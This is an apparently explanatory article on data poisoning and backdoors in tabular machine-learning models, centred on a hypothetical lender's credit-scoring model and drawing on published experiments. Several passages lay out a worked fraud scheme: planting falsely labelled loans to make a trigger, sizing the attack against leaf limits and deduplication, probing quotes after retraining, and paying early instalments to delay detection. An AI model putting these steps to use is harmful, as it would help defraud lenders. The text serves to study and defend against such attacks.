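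The 2020 paper also proves that some models can't resist this kind of attack. If a model trained on n records decides separately for each of k groups, an attacker needs at most n/k planted records for a better than even chance of changing the result. With 50 groups in 100,000 loans, that is 2,000 records. The proof is about the worst case and covers only automatic defences, with no human checking the data.

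### Measurements on tabular models since 2025

The newest results on tabular data show that the same model can resist random errors and still fail because of a single well-placed record. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested this on 30 public datasets with at most 2,400 training rows. For each test case that a model had got right, Alparslan replaced one training row with an exact copy of that case, but with the wrong label, and retrained the model.

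That one mislabeled row reversed 98.7% of the correct predictions of a random forest and 52% of those of CatBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. For logistic regression, it reversed only 1.8%. Copies with the true label reversed no predictions in any of the three models, so the false label caused the reversals.

A random forest's design probably explains its result. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, which includes any given row about 63% of the time. A fully grown tree whose sample includes the false copy repeats that copy's label, so a majority of the trees vote for the wrong answer. Boosted trees are usually shallower, so the false copy shares a branch with genuine rows. Logistic regression fits one weight per field to the whole table, so a single row barely changes the weights.

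Random errors had the opposite effect in the image tests by Khan and Abusager, where logistic regression suffered most and the random forest barely changed. A random forest decides by majority vote, and scattered false labels rarely cause most of its trees to misclassify the same case. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), however, a random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were false, while gradient boosting held up well.

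Alparslan also tested two tabular foundation models, which learn in advance from many artificial tables and read a user's labeled rows only when making a prediction. One false copy reversed 53% of the correct predictions in one model and 65% in the other, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Performance on the remaining rows hardly changed. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the next training run to affect such a model, and can delete the false row after the decision is made.

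Lowering these models' overall accuracy takes far more false rows. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, gave two models 2,000 rows of network traffic and relabeled some of the attacks as harmless. With 5% of the labels wrong, both models still classified more than 99% of the test traffic correctly. With 20% wrong, one classified 98.9% correctly and the other 88.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) relabeled the rows closest on average to all the others, but this lowered the accuracy of the three models it tested by only about 3 to 4 percentage points.

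Alparslan's attacker has to know every field of the target case in advance, as someone planning to submit an application could. The 52% for CatBoost can't be used as a forecast for the lender, partly because the lender's 80,000 training loans may include more genuine borrowers who resemble the target. But Alparslan counted a prediction as reversed only when it crossed 50%, while a risky applicant at the lender only needs a predicted risk below 15%.

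### Why testing can miss the damage

A model can fail on a small group with little change in its overall accuracy. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabeled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a collection of about 9,600 traffic sounds. Those 48 were a small part of the collection but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The resulting model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, and even a complete failure on a group can't reduce overall accuracy by more than the group's share. By the same limit, errors on the motorcycle loans could lower the lender's overall accuracy by at most 2 points.

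Dahme's test recordings had true labels, so a separate score for trucks would have exposed the fault. The lender, however, takes its test loans from the same files as its training loans, so about 24 of the 120 false labels end up in the test set. Of the 400 motorcycle loans there, 80 really defaulted, but the file shows 56. That is a default rate of 14%, exactly what the model predicts, so even an analyst who suspected this group and checked it separately would find no error.

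Poisoning even raises the model's overall score. The clean model refused all 400 of these loans and was right about 80 of them. The poisoned model approves all 400, and 344 of those decisions are correct according to the test file. If nothing else changes, the number of correct decisions out of 20,000 rises from 17,420 (87.1%) to 17,684 (88.4%).

Correcting the test labels would lower accuracy only to 88.3%, because accuracy gives equal weight to refusing a good borrower and approving a defaulter. But the lender's policy of refusing anyone with a predicted default risk above 15% makes sense if a default costs about 5.7 times as much as a repaid loan earns. At that ratio, the 80 defaults cost more than the 320 good loans earn.

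Published experiments usually measure damage on clean test data, as both papers by Jagielski's teams did. The damage they report is what a company would find if it kept a clean test set out of the attacker's reach. A company that tests on files from the poisoned store should expect to find less damage, and possibly none. Dahme rates the files that split records into training and test sets as highly exposed to false labels too.

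### When distortion fails or becomes visible

Groups whose default rate is far from the cut-off are harder to attack. If 800 of the 2,000 motorcycle borrowers had defaulted, the intruder would have to relabel 501 of those defaults as repaid, and anyone who compared a handful of the group's repaid loans with the bank statements would probably find a false one. Genuine records of the same kind also offer protection. In Alparslan's tests of the foundation models, a single false copy never overrode a true copy of the same case already in the data.

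Attackers who can't write false records may be unable to harm a model. Nassiri and colleagues also tried an attack that only selected which genuine, correctly labeled rows the model would see, favouring those that looked most like the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall consistently, even when they picked 20% of the rows this way. Selection can still do damage in other cases. Koh and Liang's hospital model went wrong after 20 children's records, most of a very small group, were removed from its training data.

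Poisoning that harms a large group is harder to hide. In *Adversarial Bias* (2025), Chan and Tong attacked models trained on 800 German credit records to make them treat men and women differently. They added one poisoned record for every genuine one. For a decision tree, the gap between the sexes in favourable predictions widened by 64 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 21.5 points. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and the share of frauds it caught from 88% to 47%. A company that tested either model on clean data would probably not deploy it.

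To detect poisoning that affects a small group, the lender needs true labels and a separate result for that group. If it took the outcomes of the 400 motorcycle test loans from bank statements, it would find 80 defaults where the model predicted 56, far more than chance would explain. The total for all 20,000 test loans would still look normal, with 1,600 defaults against a predicted 1,576. Jagielski and colleagues also suggest a carefully checked set of test records as a way around their proof, but note that the owner must know which groups to examine. A sudden change in decisions is another clue, since the lender used to refuse these applicants and now approves them all.

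If nobody notices the altered records, about 200 of 1,000 motorcycle borrowers approved at an estimated risk of 14% will eventually default, instead of the expected 140. The collections department will see this, but perhaps only after two years, and its labels then go into the same bucket as before. An intruder who still has access can change 60 of the defaults to "repaid", and the recorded default rate will be 14% again.

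## How a model learns a hidden trigger

The false labels on the motorcycle loans changed the estimate for every young applicant who wanted a motorcycle, so a lender with the true outcomes could find the damage. A backdoor changes the estimates for applications that carry the trigger and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The attacker chooses when to submit an application with the trigger.

### The two conditions

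Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, define a successful backdoor by two conditions:

$$F_{\theta^{*}}(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every input } x$$

$$F_{\theta^{*}}(x) \approx F_{\theta}(x) \quad \text{for every clean input } x$$

Here F with settings θ is the model that would have been trained on untouched records, and F with settings θ* is the model trained on the poisoned records. T puts the trigger into an input, and y_t is the output the attacker wants. At the lender, T might turn any application into one for a boat loan of exactly $7,310, and y_t would be approval.

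Few attacks work on every input, so researchers usually relax the first condition. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, require only that the model give the attacker's output with a probability of at least 1 − ε on inputs from other classes. An attack success rate of 90% corresponds to ε = 0.1. They also require that the trigger leave the true answer unchanged. For example, putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't make it a different sign, and asking for a boat doesn't make a bad borrower a good one.

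The second condition is often relaxed too. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) require only that the model's accuracy on the user's own test data stay above the level the user demands. This is weaker than requiring unchanged outputs, because two models that get 17,400 and 17,420 test loans right could still disagree about hundreds of applicants.

### How training produces the rule

Suppose an attacker picks 400 of the lender's 80,000 training records, all for borrowers to whom a model trained on clean data would assign a 40% risk of default. The attacker changes each record to show a $7,310 boat loan and labels it "repaid". Training then minimizes the usual loss over the altered and unaltered records together.

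While the model still gives the 400 planted records a 40% risk, each adds −log(0.60), or about 0.51, to the loss, for a total of 204. If the next trees separate the $7,310 boat loans from the rest and lower their estimated risk to 1%, that total falls to about 4. The program chooses branches by how much they reduce the loss, and this one reduces it by about 200 while adding almost no error elsewhere, because hardly any genuine borrowers asked for such a loan. The planted borrowers differ in income, age and job, so only the trigger predicts their label well.

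*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same process geometrically. The planted records form a dense cluster in one region of the possible inputs, and training shifts the model's decision boundary to fit them. The attack works best where genuine records are sparse or the model's confidence was already low.

The rule that links a trigger to a wrong output can be visible inside a neural network. Gu and colleagues trained a network to misread traffic signs with a sticker on them, and found three groups of units in one of its later layers that became active only when the sticker was present. The other units behaved the same with or without it.

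### Why rare values need fewer planted records

Genuine records that happen to carry the trigger work against the attacker. Suppose g genuine loans have the trigger, a share q of them defaulted, and the attacker plants m records labeled "repaid". If the model treats these loans as a group of their own, its best estimate for them is qg/(g + m). This falls below the lender's 15% line when

$$m > g\left(\frac{q}{0.15} - 1\right)$$

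If 40% of the genuine loans default, the attacker needs at least 11 planted records when 6 genuine loans carry the trigger, and at least 1,001 when 600 do. Many programs for boosted trees limit how far a handful of records can move an estimate, so 11 might not be enough in practice.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, attacked three kinds of neural network on four public tables, using three fields as the trigger. When they set the fields to the lowest values in the data, a poisoning rate of at most 0.4% gave an attack success rate near 100% in every case but one. They needed a rate of up to 3% when they used the most common values instead. They also found that fields with evenly spread values tend to make worse triggers than fields with most values bunched together.

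### Why the model needs spare capacity

A model can learn a backdoor only if it has room for a rule that its ordinary work does not use. Manoj and Blum measure this room as memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, to which some model of the given type can assign any labels at all while still classifying ordinary data correctly. For every choice of labels b₁ to b_k there must be a model h with

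$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) = h^{*}(x)\right] = 1$$

where D is the distribution of ordinary data and h* is the true rule. Since h may contradict the true rule on these sets and still be right about ordinary data with probability 1, ordinary data must practically never fall in them.

A linear model, which separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, can have a capacity of zero. This happens when the line must pass through a fixed point and genuine data fill the whole space on both sides of it, because any turn of the line then misclassifies some of the data. But if the lender's table has 50 numerical columns and 5 of them are always zero, the weights on those 5 columns don't affect how the model classifies any genuine loan. The attacker can use them freely, so the capacity is at least 5.

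Manoj and Blum's third example is closer to a decision tree. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model may switch between "yes" and "no" up to d times, while the true rule switches only s times. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because singling out one point takes two extra switches. Isolating $7,310 in a tree also takes two cuts, one below that amount and one above it.

"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" proves that a backdoor is possible only if the model has spare memorization capacity, which is the number of inputs it can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. A backdoor is possible when this capacity, counted over the inputs that the available triggers can produce, is at least one, and impossible when it is zero. The number of planted records that suffices depends on how complex the model is and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor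 to be. It doesn't depend on the number of clean records, so doubling them would not force the attacker to plant more.

The proof assumes that some model of the chosen type can classify all the data without error and that training finds a model with no training errors. Loan data do not fit the first assumption, because two borrowers with identical forms can have different outcomes. Genuine data must also never contain the trigger, or the number of records the attacker has to plant will depend on the size of the clean data. If 6 in 100,000 genuine loans have the trigger, a set of 200,000 will contain 12 such loans, and the attacker in the earlier calculation will have to plant about twice as many records.

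Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested the role of capacity by gradually increasing the weight of the planted records during training, from zero to that of ordinary records. The more complex the model could become, the sooner it learned the trigger. When they penalised complexity strongly enough, some models stayed accurate on clean pictures while the backdoor failed. Most of these tests used only 1,500 training pictures and two classes, and none used decision trees. Limiting the number of branches might similarly protect the lender, but it could also remove branches that describe small groups of real borrowers.

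### The first demonstrations, in 2017

Gu and colleagues first planted a trigger in a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original pictures. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. In each case the network gave the wrong digit for at least 99.91% of the triggered pictures, and its error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when triggered pictures made up only 10% of the training set.

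They then used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs and a trigger the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean pictures. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

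The attacker in these experiments was a dishonest contractor who trained the network for a customer. In some of the digit tests, the researchers had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. Someone who can only write to a storage bucket cannot change those settings.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much less powerful attacker, who could add a few pictures to the training set of a face-recognition system but could not see the other pictures or the model's design. The training set had around 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. Five noisy copies of one person's photograph, labeled with someone else's name, were enough to make the system misidentify that photograph every time, in all ten repetitions. The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary test pictures was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared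 with 97.83% for the clean model.

Researchers pasted a pair of glasses onto pictures of other people's faces to create a trigger that anyone could wear. With 57 planted pictures and medium-sized glasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Different glasses never activated the backdoor. The researchers also photographed five friends in real sunglasses and reading glasses, and the attack worked much better for some faces than for others.

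The 57 planted pictures made up roughly a tenth of those under the chosen name, because each person had only about 470 pictures on average. The poisoning rate across all 600,000 pictures, about 0.01%, therefore makes the attack look easier than it was. The lender's training set has just two classes, and 57 planted loans would be less than 0.1% of its 73,600 repaid loans.

### Planted records with correct labels

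In both of these papers, the attacker gave planted pictures false labels that anyone looking at the pictures could spot. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry asked whether an attacker could succeed without false labels. They first put the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class. This clean-label poisoning mostly failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

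Turner and colleagues explain that the network could classify these pictures correctly without the trigger, so training did little to make it learn the trigger. The same applies to the lender's model. If the attacker plants 400 boat loans from sound borrowers, to whom the model already gives a 5% risk, the model's total loss on these loans is about 20.5. Learning the trigger could reduce this loss by only 16.5, compared with 200 for loans from the risky borrowers.

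The researchers therefore made the planted pictures harder to recognise while keeping the labels plausible to a human. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly toward another class. The other, which worked better, added small changes calculated to mislead a separate network. Poisoning as little as 1.5% of the target class then gave a much higher attack success rate for almost all classes.

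A recent experiment on gradient-boosted trees confirms how much the choice of records matters. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise malicious Windows programs from tables of file properties. They put a trigger on harmless files amounting to 1% of the training set and left the labels alone. On the newer of two datasets, a trigger made of rare values succeeded on 15.7% of malicious files when they picked the harmless files at random, and on 99.1% when they picked harmless files that resembled malware. They changed only the tables and did not check whether a working program could have these properties.

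A borrower could attempt the same thing at the lender, with every label true, by looking risky on paper, asking for a $7,310 boat loan and repaying it. However, the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%, so learning the trigger from 400 such borrowers would reduce the model's training loss by at most about 61, and they would have to borrow $2.9 million between them. Someone with write access to the loan files can avoid these limits by changing labels.

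Attacks that keep the labels correct, called clean-label attacks, are usually less efficient. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks on images need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. Pleiter and colleagues needed 37 planted records with false labels to backdoor one network trained on a table of forest data, and 121 with correct labels to get a similar result. They did not try to optimise the clean-label attack.

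An attacker can also keep the trigger itself out of the planted records, so an employee searching the training set for it would not find it. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes attacks in which the planted pictures look natural and carry correct labels, but a neural network represents them internally much as it represents pictures with the trigger.

### Triggers made of several ordinary values

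An attacker can make a trigger by combining values that are each common, which attracts less attention than something unusual, such as a loan of $7,310 for a boat. If 10% of borrowers give a certain loan purpose, 2% have a certain job and 1% ask for a certain amount, and the three are unrelated, only 2 loans in 100,000 have all three. When Pleiter and colleagues tested common values, no clean record had the full combination. Adding fields helped the attacker only slightly, and made almost no difference at poisoning rates above 0.5%.

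The fields in a real file are related, so an arbitrary combination of values can look odd even if each value is common. Severi and colleagues avoided this by choosing values that already occur together in harmless files. Even with 32 fields in the trigger, hundreds or thousands of genuine files matched it. When they chose each value separately, no genuine file matched after they had set three or four fields.

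Utomo and colleagues measured what the attacker loses by making the planted records blend in. The table shows their results for harmless files that resembled malware, with the older dataset first. The last column gives the share of planted records that a filter for unusual records removed.

| Trigger values | Attack success rate | Removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest values on file | 97.9% and 99.1% | 100% and 100% |
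| High but normal values (95th percentile) | 93.7% and 92.7% | 6.3% and 29.1% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 86.9% and 72.3% | 0% and 2.6% |

The success rates come from models trained on unfiltered data. If the lender ran such a filter first, the rarest values would be the worst choice for the attacker, because the filter would remove all the planted records before training. The drawback of a natural trigger is that honest applicants sometimes have the same combination. The model will approve them too, so the second condition for a backdoor is less fully met.

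A trigger can be a consistent shift in values rather than a fixed set of values. Tajalli and colleagues add the same shift to every record, across both numerical fields and categories such as occupation, which they first convert to numbers. The planted records end up with different values, so a search for repeated entries would not find them. The attack reached success rates of up to 100% on neural networks and on gradient-boosted trees.

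### Why ordinary tests do not reveal the rule

A test can only measure a model's behaviour on the inputs it contains. Gu and colleagues point out that a test set of clean pictures can't expose a backdoor, however large it is. Suppose the trigger is a request for a $7,310 boat loan, which 1 in 100,000 honest applicants makes. The chance that the lender's 20,000 test loans include no such request is 0.99999 to the power of 20,000, or about 82%. If they included one and the model got it wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.005 percentage points.

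Planted records that end up in the test set would not help either, because their false labels make the approvals look correct, as they did for the motorcycle loans.

To detect the rule, a tester would have to submit an application containing the trigger and know that it should be refused. Finding the trigger by guessing would be slow, because 15 loan purposes and every whole-dollar amount from $1,000 to $40,000 make 585,015 combinations. The tester would not need the exact amount, because a tree usually splits between amounts in the training data, so a few neighbouring amounts would also work. But a real trigger could also involve the applicant's job, age or postcode.

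### What ends a backdoor and what may not

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to train a new model from scratch on data without the planted records. This can happen even if no one notices the attack. If the lender trains only on loans from the past three years, planted records dated July 2026 drop out of the training set in August 2029. Until then, every monthly retraining recreates the backdoor. After that, restoring an old copy of the files could bring it back.

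Fraud can weaken a backdoor sooner. Every boat loan that the attacker takes and never repays eventually enters the files as a default with the trigger. If the model treats records with the trigger as their own group and 400 planted records are labeled "repaid", its estimated default rate for that group reaches 15% once the training set contains 71 of these defaults. An attacker who still has write access can relabel the defaults as repaid.

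Further training on clean data does not necessarily remove the rule. Clean records do not contain the trigger, so the loss on them does not depend on how the model handles triggered inputs, and minimizing it does not directly correct the rule. If the lender updates its model by adding new trees to the old ones, the branch for $7,310 boat loans stays in place.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining, using a backdoored network that classified American traffic signs. Before retraining, the network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs bearing the trigger, a sticker. They then retrained its last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting the network might. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. For a network adapted from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7%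 and 70.2%. The backdoor was much weaker after retraining but had not disappeared, partly because the earlier layers, which detected the sticker, had not changed.

Pleiter and colleagues removed half of the units in certain layers of a backdoored network, which cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 70.2%. Training on 20,000 clean records then raised clean accuracy to 92.1% and the attack success rate to 4.2%. This kind of repair failed in more than three quarters of the results against the newer attack by Tajalli and colleagues.

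## How a credit-scoring model could be made to approve fraudulent applications

Suppose an intruder with write access to a lender's loan files wants the lender's model to approve people it would normally refuse. The intruder picks three answers from the application form that rarely occur together: a loan for dental work, a 30-month term and an application sent by post. Each answer is fairly common, but only two of the lender's 80,000 training loans combine all three. One of those borrowers repaid and the other defaulted.

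The intruder adds false loans with the same three answers to the monthly files and labels them all "repaid". The lender randomly assigns about a fifth of all loans to the test set, so the intruder adds 63 to get about 50 into the training set. The next training run then includes 52 loans with this combination, one of which is a default. If a decision tree puts these 52 in a separate leaf (a group of records that all get the same estimate), it predicts a default risk of 1/52, or 1.9%.

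An applicant with a poor repayment history, whose risk of default the model would normally put at 30%, can now get a loan. They request $12,000 for dental work, choose the 30-month term and apply by mail. The poisoned model's risk estimate is far below the lender's 15% cutoff, so it approves the application. If the identity and income checks find no problems, the lender pays out. Twenty such borrowers would collect $240,000.

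Five planted loans would be enough to lower the estimate to 1/7, or 14.3%. The other 45 make training more likely to separate the group, and they offset some of the later defaults.

### What a minimum leaf size changes

The 1.9% estimate requires a tree that can make a leaf out of 52 loans. Programs that build trees let the user set a minimum number of records per leaf, so that the model doesn't turn a handful of accidents into a rule. With a minimum of 170, the 52 dental loans have to share a leaf with at least 118 others. Suppose these are older loans to similarly risky borrowers, made before the lender adopted its present cut-off, and that 30% of them defaulted. The leaf's estimate is then

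$$\frac{1 + 0.30 \times 118}{170} = \frac{36.4}{170} \approx 21.4\%$$

and the lender declines the application. Without the planted loans the estimate would have been about 30%, so the attack moved it by almost nine points and still failed.

The intruder could respond by planting 87 loans in the leaf instead of 50, which would lower the estimate to 14.9%. The minimum leaf size therefore raises the number of planted loans needed from 5 to 87, which is still only about 0.1% of the training set.

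A single tree is also a simplification, because the lender's model adds up many trees. The planted loans may share a leaf with different neighbours in each tree, so small downward corrections for the planted loans can accumulate, while corrections for any one neighbour mostly do not. The protection the minimum gives depends on the number of trees and on how strongly each one corrects the last.

### One record or several hundred

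An experiment with insurance data shows how widely the number of planted records can vary. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained on two public tables.

The first table described health-insurance customers by age, weight, job, city, smoking and similar fields. The models predicted the amount each customer would claim, which ranged from 1,122 to 63,770. An attacker would want a low prediction to get a cheap premium. The researchers invented three customers, all smokers with diabetes, and gave each a recorded claim of only 12,645. They then added up to 30 copies of one customer to the training set, retraining the models as they added more.

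A single copy halved the prediction for that customer. To test whether the models had learned a pattern as well as a record, the researchers made 20 variations that kept certain fields, such as job, city and disease, and changed most of the others. The typical prediction for these variations also fell quickly. They then varied the planted records too, so that only the pattern repeated. The boosted trees' prediction for the original customer fell more slowly in this test, but both models still learned all three patterns from a few records. The overall error on test data hardly changed.

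Halving an applicant's estimated risk does not always change the lender's decision. The lender approves only applicants below 15%, so it would still refuse a bad applicant whose estimate fell from 30% to 15%. One of the three invented customers was 74 years old, while the oldest real customer in the table was 64, so a simple range check would have caught that record.

The second table held 15,420 car-insurance claims, of which 923 were fraudulent. The attacker wanted the models to classify a fraudulent claim as honest. The researchers added planted claims ten at a time, up to 1,000. In most cases they needed at least 200 identical copies before the model classified even the copied claim as honest.

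The most successful pattern included a misspelt car make, "Mecedes", which appeared only three times in the training set. Planting 40 copies of a claim with this pattern changed the neural network's prediction for that claim, but changing its prediction for most variations took more than 200 copies, and the boosted trees required even more. When the researchers varied the planted claims, the boosted trees did not learn the pattern even from 1,000 of them. The neural network accepted the original claim in one of three of these attacks, after more than 200 planted claims. In all the attacks, the models detected as many frauds as before and did not raise more false alarms.

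| | Health claims | Car-insurance fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine training records | 11,123 | 12,335 |
| Minimum records per leaf (boosted trees) | 27 | 170 |
| Identical copies needed to shift the copied record | 1 | Usually 200 or more |
| Varied records against boosted trees | A few were enough | 1,000 were not enough |
| Overall performance | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |

Kühlem and colleagues offer several explanations. The health table has fewer fields, and some that strongly influence the prediction contain rare values, which make good triggers. The fraud models were also simpler, and the researchers had tuned them to miss as few frauds as possible. The boosted trees caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test set but also flagged 639 of the 1,450 honest claims.

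During training, each fraudulent claim counted about 60 times as much as an honest one. A leaf with four frauds would therefore need 243 honest claims, genuine or planted, before its score fell below one half. At the lender's 15% cutoff, six repaid loans outweigh one default. By this estimate, an attacker would need only about a tenth as many records against the lender, so the failure of the fraud attack should not reassure the lender much.

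The researchers retrained the models in several sizes to test the role of complexity. Cutting the health model's trees from 41 leaves to 25 and then 10 made the model more resistant to attack. Shrinking the neural network from 52,291 adjustable values to 2,641 made no visible difference. Raising the fraud model's limit from 52 leaves per tree to 100 and 150 also had no notable effect. But the fraud model became far easier to attack when they allowed 500 leaves per tree, lowered the minimum leaf size from 170 to 20, and added more trees.

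The higher leaf limits probably had no effect because each leaf had to hold at least 170 records. Each tree in the fraud model was trained on about 36% of roughly 15,000 records, including artificial frauds the researchers had added to balance the data. Those 5,400 or so records could fill little more than 30 leaves, so no tree could reach even the old limit of 52.

A rough calculation may also explain why one record had such a large effect in the health model. A record that shares a leaf with 26 others supplies 1/27 of the leaf's correction, and the program applied 22.5% of each correction. If the neighbours' errors cancel out, each tree that includes the record removes about 1/120 of the record's error, which can add up to half over more than a hundred trees. The same calculation for the fraud model gives about 1/4,300 per tree over at most 56 trees, or little more than 1% in total. A lender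 could do this calculation for its own settings before spending money on anything else.

### Larger tables and newer attacks

In their 2023 study of tabular transformers, neural networks that weigh the fields of a record against each other, Pleiter and colleagues used public tables that included one of about 589,000 loans with 68 fields. They also attacked XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. On the loan table, the attack on XGBoost succeeded every time at very low poisoning rates, even when the planted records kept their correct labels. Results were less predictable for another type of neural network, where the success rate ranged from 81% to 99% across five runs with 3% of the records poisoned and a trigger made of common values.

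For two of the transformers, fields with little influence on the prediction often made better triggers on the loan table than the most influential fields. This would help a fraudster, since a lender has much more reason to verify an applicant's income than how the form arrived.

A high success rate can overstate the effect of the poisoning. On a physics dataset, Pleiter and colleagues found that their trigger, which set features to their most common values, led even a model trained on clean data to give the attacker's answer in most cases. Something similar could happen at the lender, because replacing a bad applicant's debts with the most common value would make the applicant look like an average borrower.

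CatBack, the shifted-value attack that Tajalli and colleagues published in November 2025, was stronger. None of their five main datasets records loan defaults, and the closest are census data used to predict income, a bank's marketing records and a set of card transactions. They poisoned 1% to 10% of the training records. At 1%, the attack succeeded against XGBoost about 99% of the time on the census data, 94% to 95% on the bank's records and 99.9% on the card transactions, and accuracy on clean data stayed about the same.

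The attacker did not need to know which model the victim used. The researchers worked out the shift using their own neural network and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table. When they had only a tenth of the data and poisoned 2% of the training set, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time on the census table and 83% on the bank's records. They also gave poisoned tables to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that cleans data and trains models automatically. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs, and the service issued no warning.

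The same experiments show that results carry over poorly from one table to another. Tajalli and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack on the census table and got success rates of only 2% to 19%, although it had come close to 100% in most of the original tests. A lender can't estimate its own risk from either set of figures. CatBack's lowest poisoning rate, 1%, would require planting 800 loans in the lender's training set, 16 times the number in the dental example. The earlier study backdoored one network with 37 planted records, but it used a value higher than any in the real data, so a range check would reject it.

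### What the applicant must show and the lender still checks

A researcher can add the trigger to a test record by editing a table, but a fraudster has to find an applicant who matches it. CatBack can change every field at once, including age and occupation, which no applicant can do truthfully. Kühlem and colleagues point out that insurance customers can slightly misstate their weight, but that a false age would invalidate the contract. An attacker therefore has to decide who will use the backdoor before planting it, and may need several backdoors to make much money.

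The dental trigger avoids most of this difficulty because anyone can choose a loan term and post a form, and few lenders check what a borrower does with the money. But nobody can use the trigger if the lender stops offering 30-month loans or moves all applications online.

The lender's preparation program may also remove the pattern before training. It drops duplicates, so if the 50 planted loans were identical, only one would remain. The leaf would then hold three loans with one default, a risk of 33%. In the insurance experiments, the preparation for the neural networks discarded columns with little connection to the outcome, which could have removed a pattern that relied on one particular city. An intruder who can write to the bucket but can't read the preparation program has to guess what the program will keep and how many records to plant.

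Access to the model's outputs leaves an attacker with less to guess. Many lenders quote a rate online before a customer commits, so an attacker could request quotes with and without the trigger after each retraining, and plant more records if the quotes were the same.

A backdoor changes only the model's estimate of credit risk, so separate checks can still catch a forged passport or an invented salary. It is most useful to applicants who are poor credit risks but use their own identities and genuine documents. However, they remain liable for the debt, and the lender has their address. A fraud ring that uses stolen identities still has to get each one past the identity check.

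Human review is a weaker safeguard if the model decides which applications are reviewed. Suppose the lender's staff read only applications with an estimated risk between 10% and 20%. The lender would then pay out the dental loan, with its estimated risk of 1.9%, without review. Reviewing a random sample of all applications would give each one some chance of being read, but if only one in thousands contained the trigger, reviewers would seldom see it.

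Changes in the population over time can also weaken the attack, but not reliably. Tajalli and colleagues simulated such a change by altering a quarter of the columns in all the test data and in a quarter of the training data, then retraining. On the census table, the attack's success rate fell to 19% for one network but stayed at 99% for another.

Kühlem and colleagues conclude that getting false records into the training set is probably harder than designing them. They rate the risk from outsiders as relatively low in their two scenarios, but consider attacks comparatively easy for insiders with access to the data and models. They also warn that a single branch or broker might be able to supply enough records for an attack. Their assessment seems right for the lender too. An outsider who broke into its cloud account could sell the borrowers' data the same day, but would make money from a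 backdoor only after the next training run and a series of successful applications. A loan broker who already submits applications and earns commission on every approval has more to gain from waiting.

### Why the losses appear months later

A lender can't know on the day it pays out a loan whether the borrower will default. The first instalment usually falls due a month later, and many lenders record a default only when a payment is 90 days overdue. If the lender pays out a dental loan on 10 January and the borrower never pays anything back, the first instalment is due on 10 February and becomes 90 days overdue on 11 May. The default enters the monthly file on 1 June. By then, the model has been approving new applications for almost five months without any recorded default linked to the trigger. At one loan a week, the ring has collected about $240,000.

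Fraudsters can cheaply lengthen the delay before a default is recorded by paying the first few instalments. At 10% interest, a $12,000 loan over 30 months has instalments of about $450 a month, so paying the first three costs about $1,360 and postpones the recorded default until the file of 1 September. Honest borrowers who get into difficulty may also pay for a year or two first, so the lender can't tell from early payments whether a borrower is honest.

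Once the files contain about ten of these defaults, roughly eight of them are in the training set. The dental group then has 9 defaults in 60 loans, or 15%, and the lender starts refusing applications from that group, but it has already lost the loans it paid out in the meantime.

The lender could suspect fraud before the official label arrives. A missed first payment is an old warning sign, and the lender would know about the January loan by the middle of February. Several missed first payments among people who all wanted dental work, chose 30 months and applied by post would be hard to explain as bad luck, but someone would have to compare the applications field by field to notice the pattern.

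### Invented cases and real ones

Published accounts of poisoned credit models are experiments or invented scenarios, like the lender here. No real lender is publicly known to have paid out a loan because of a backdoor in its scoring model. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because defaults are recorded late and a lender that lost money on 20 such loans might write them off as ordinary bad debts.

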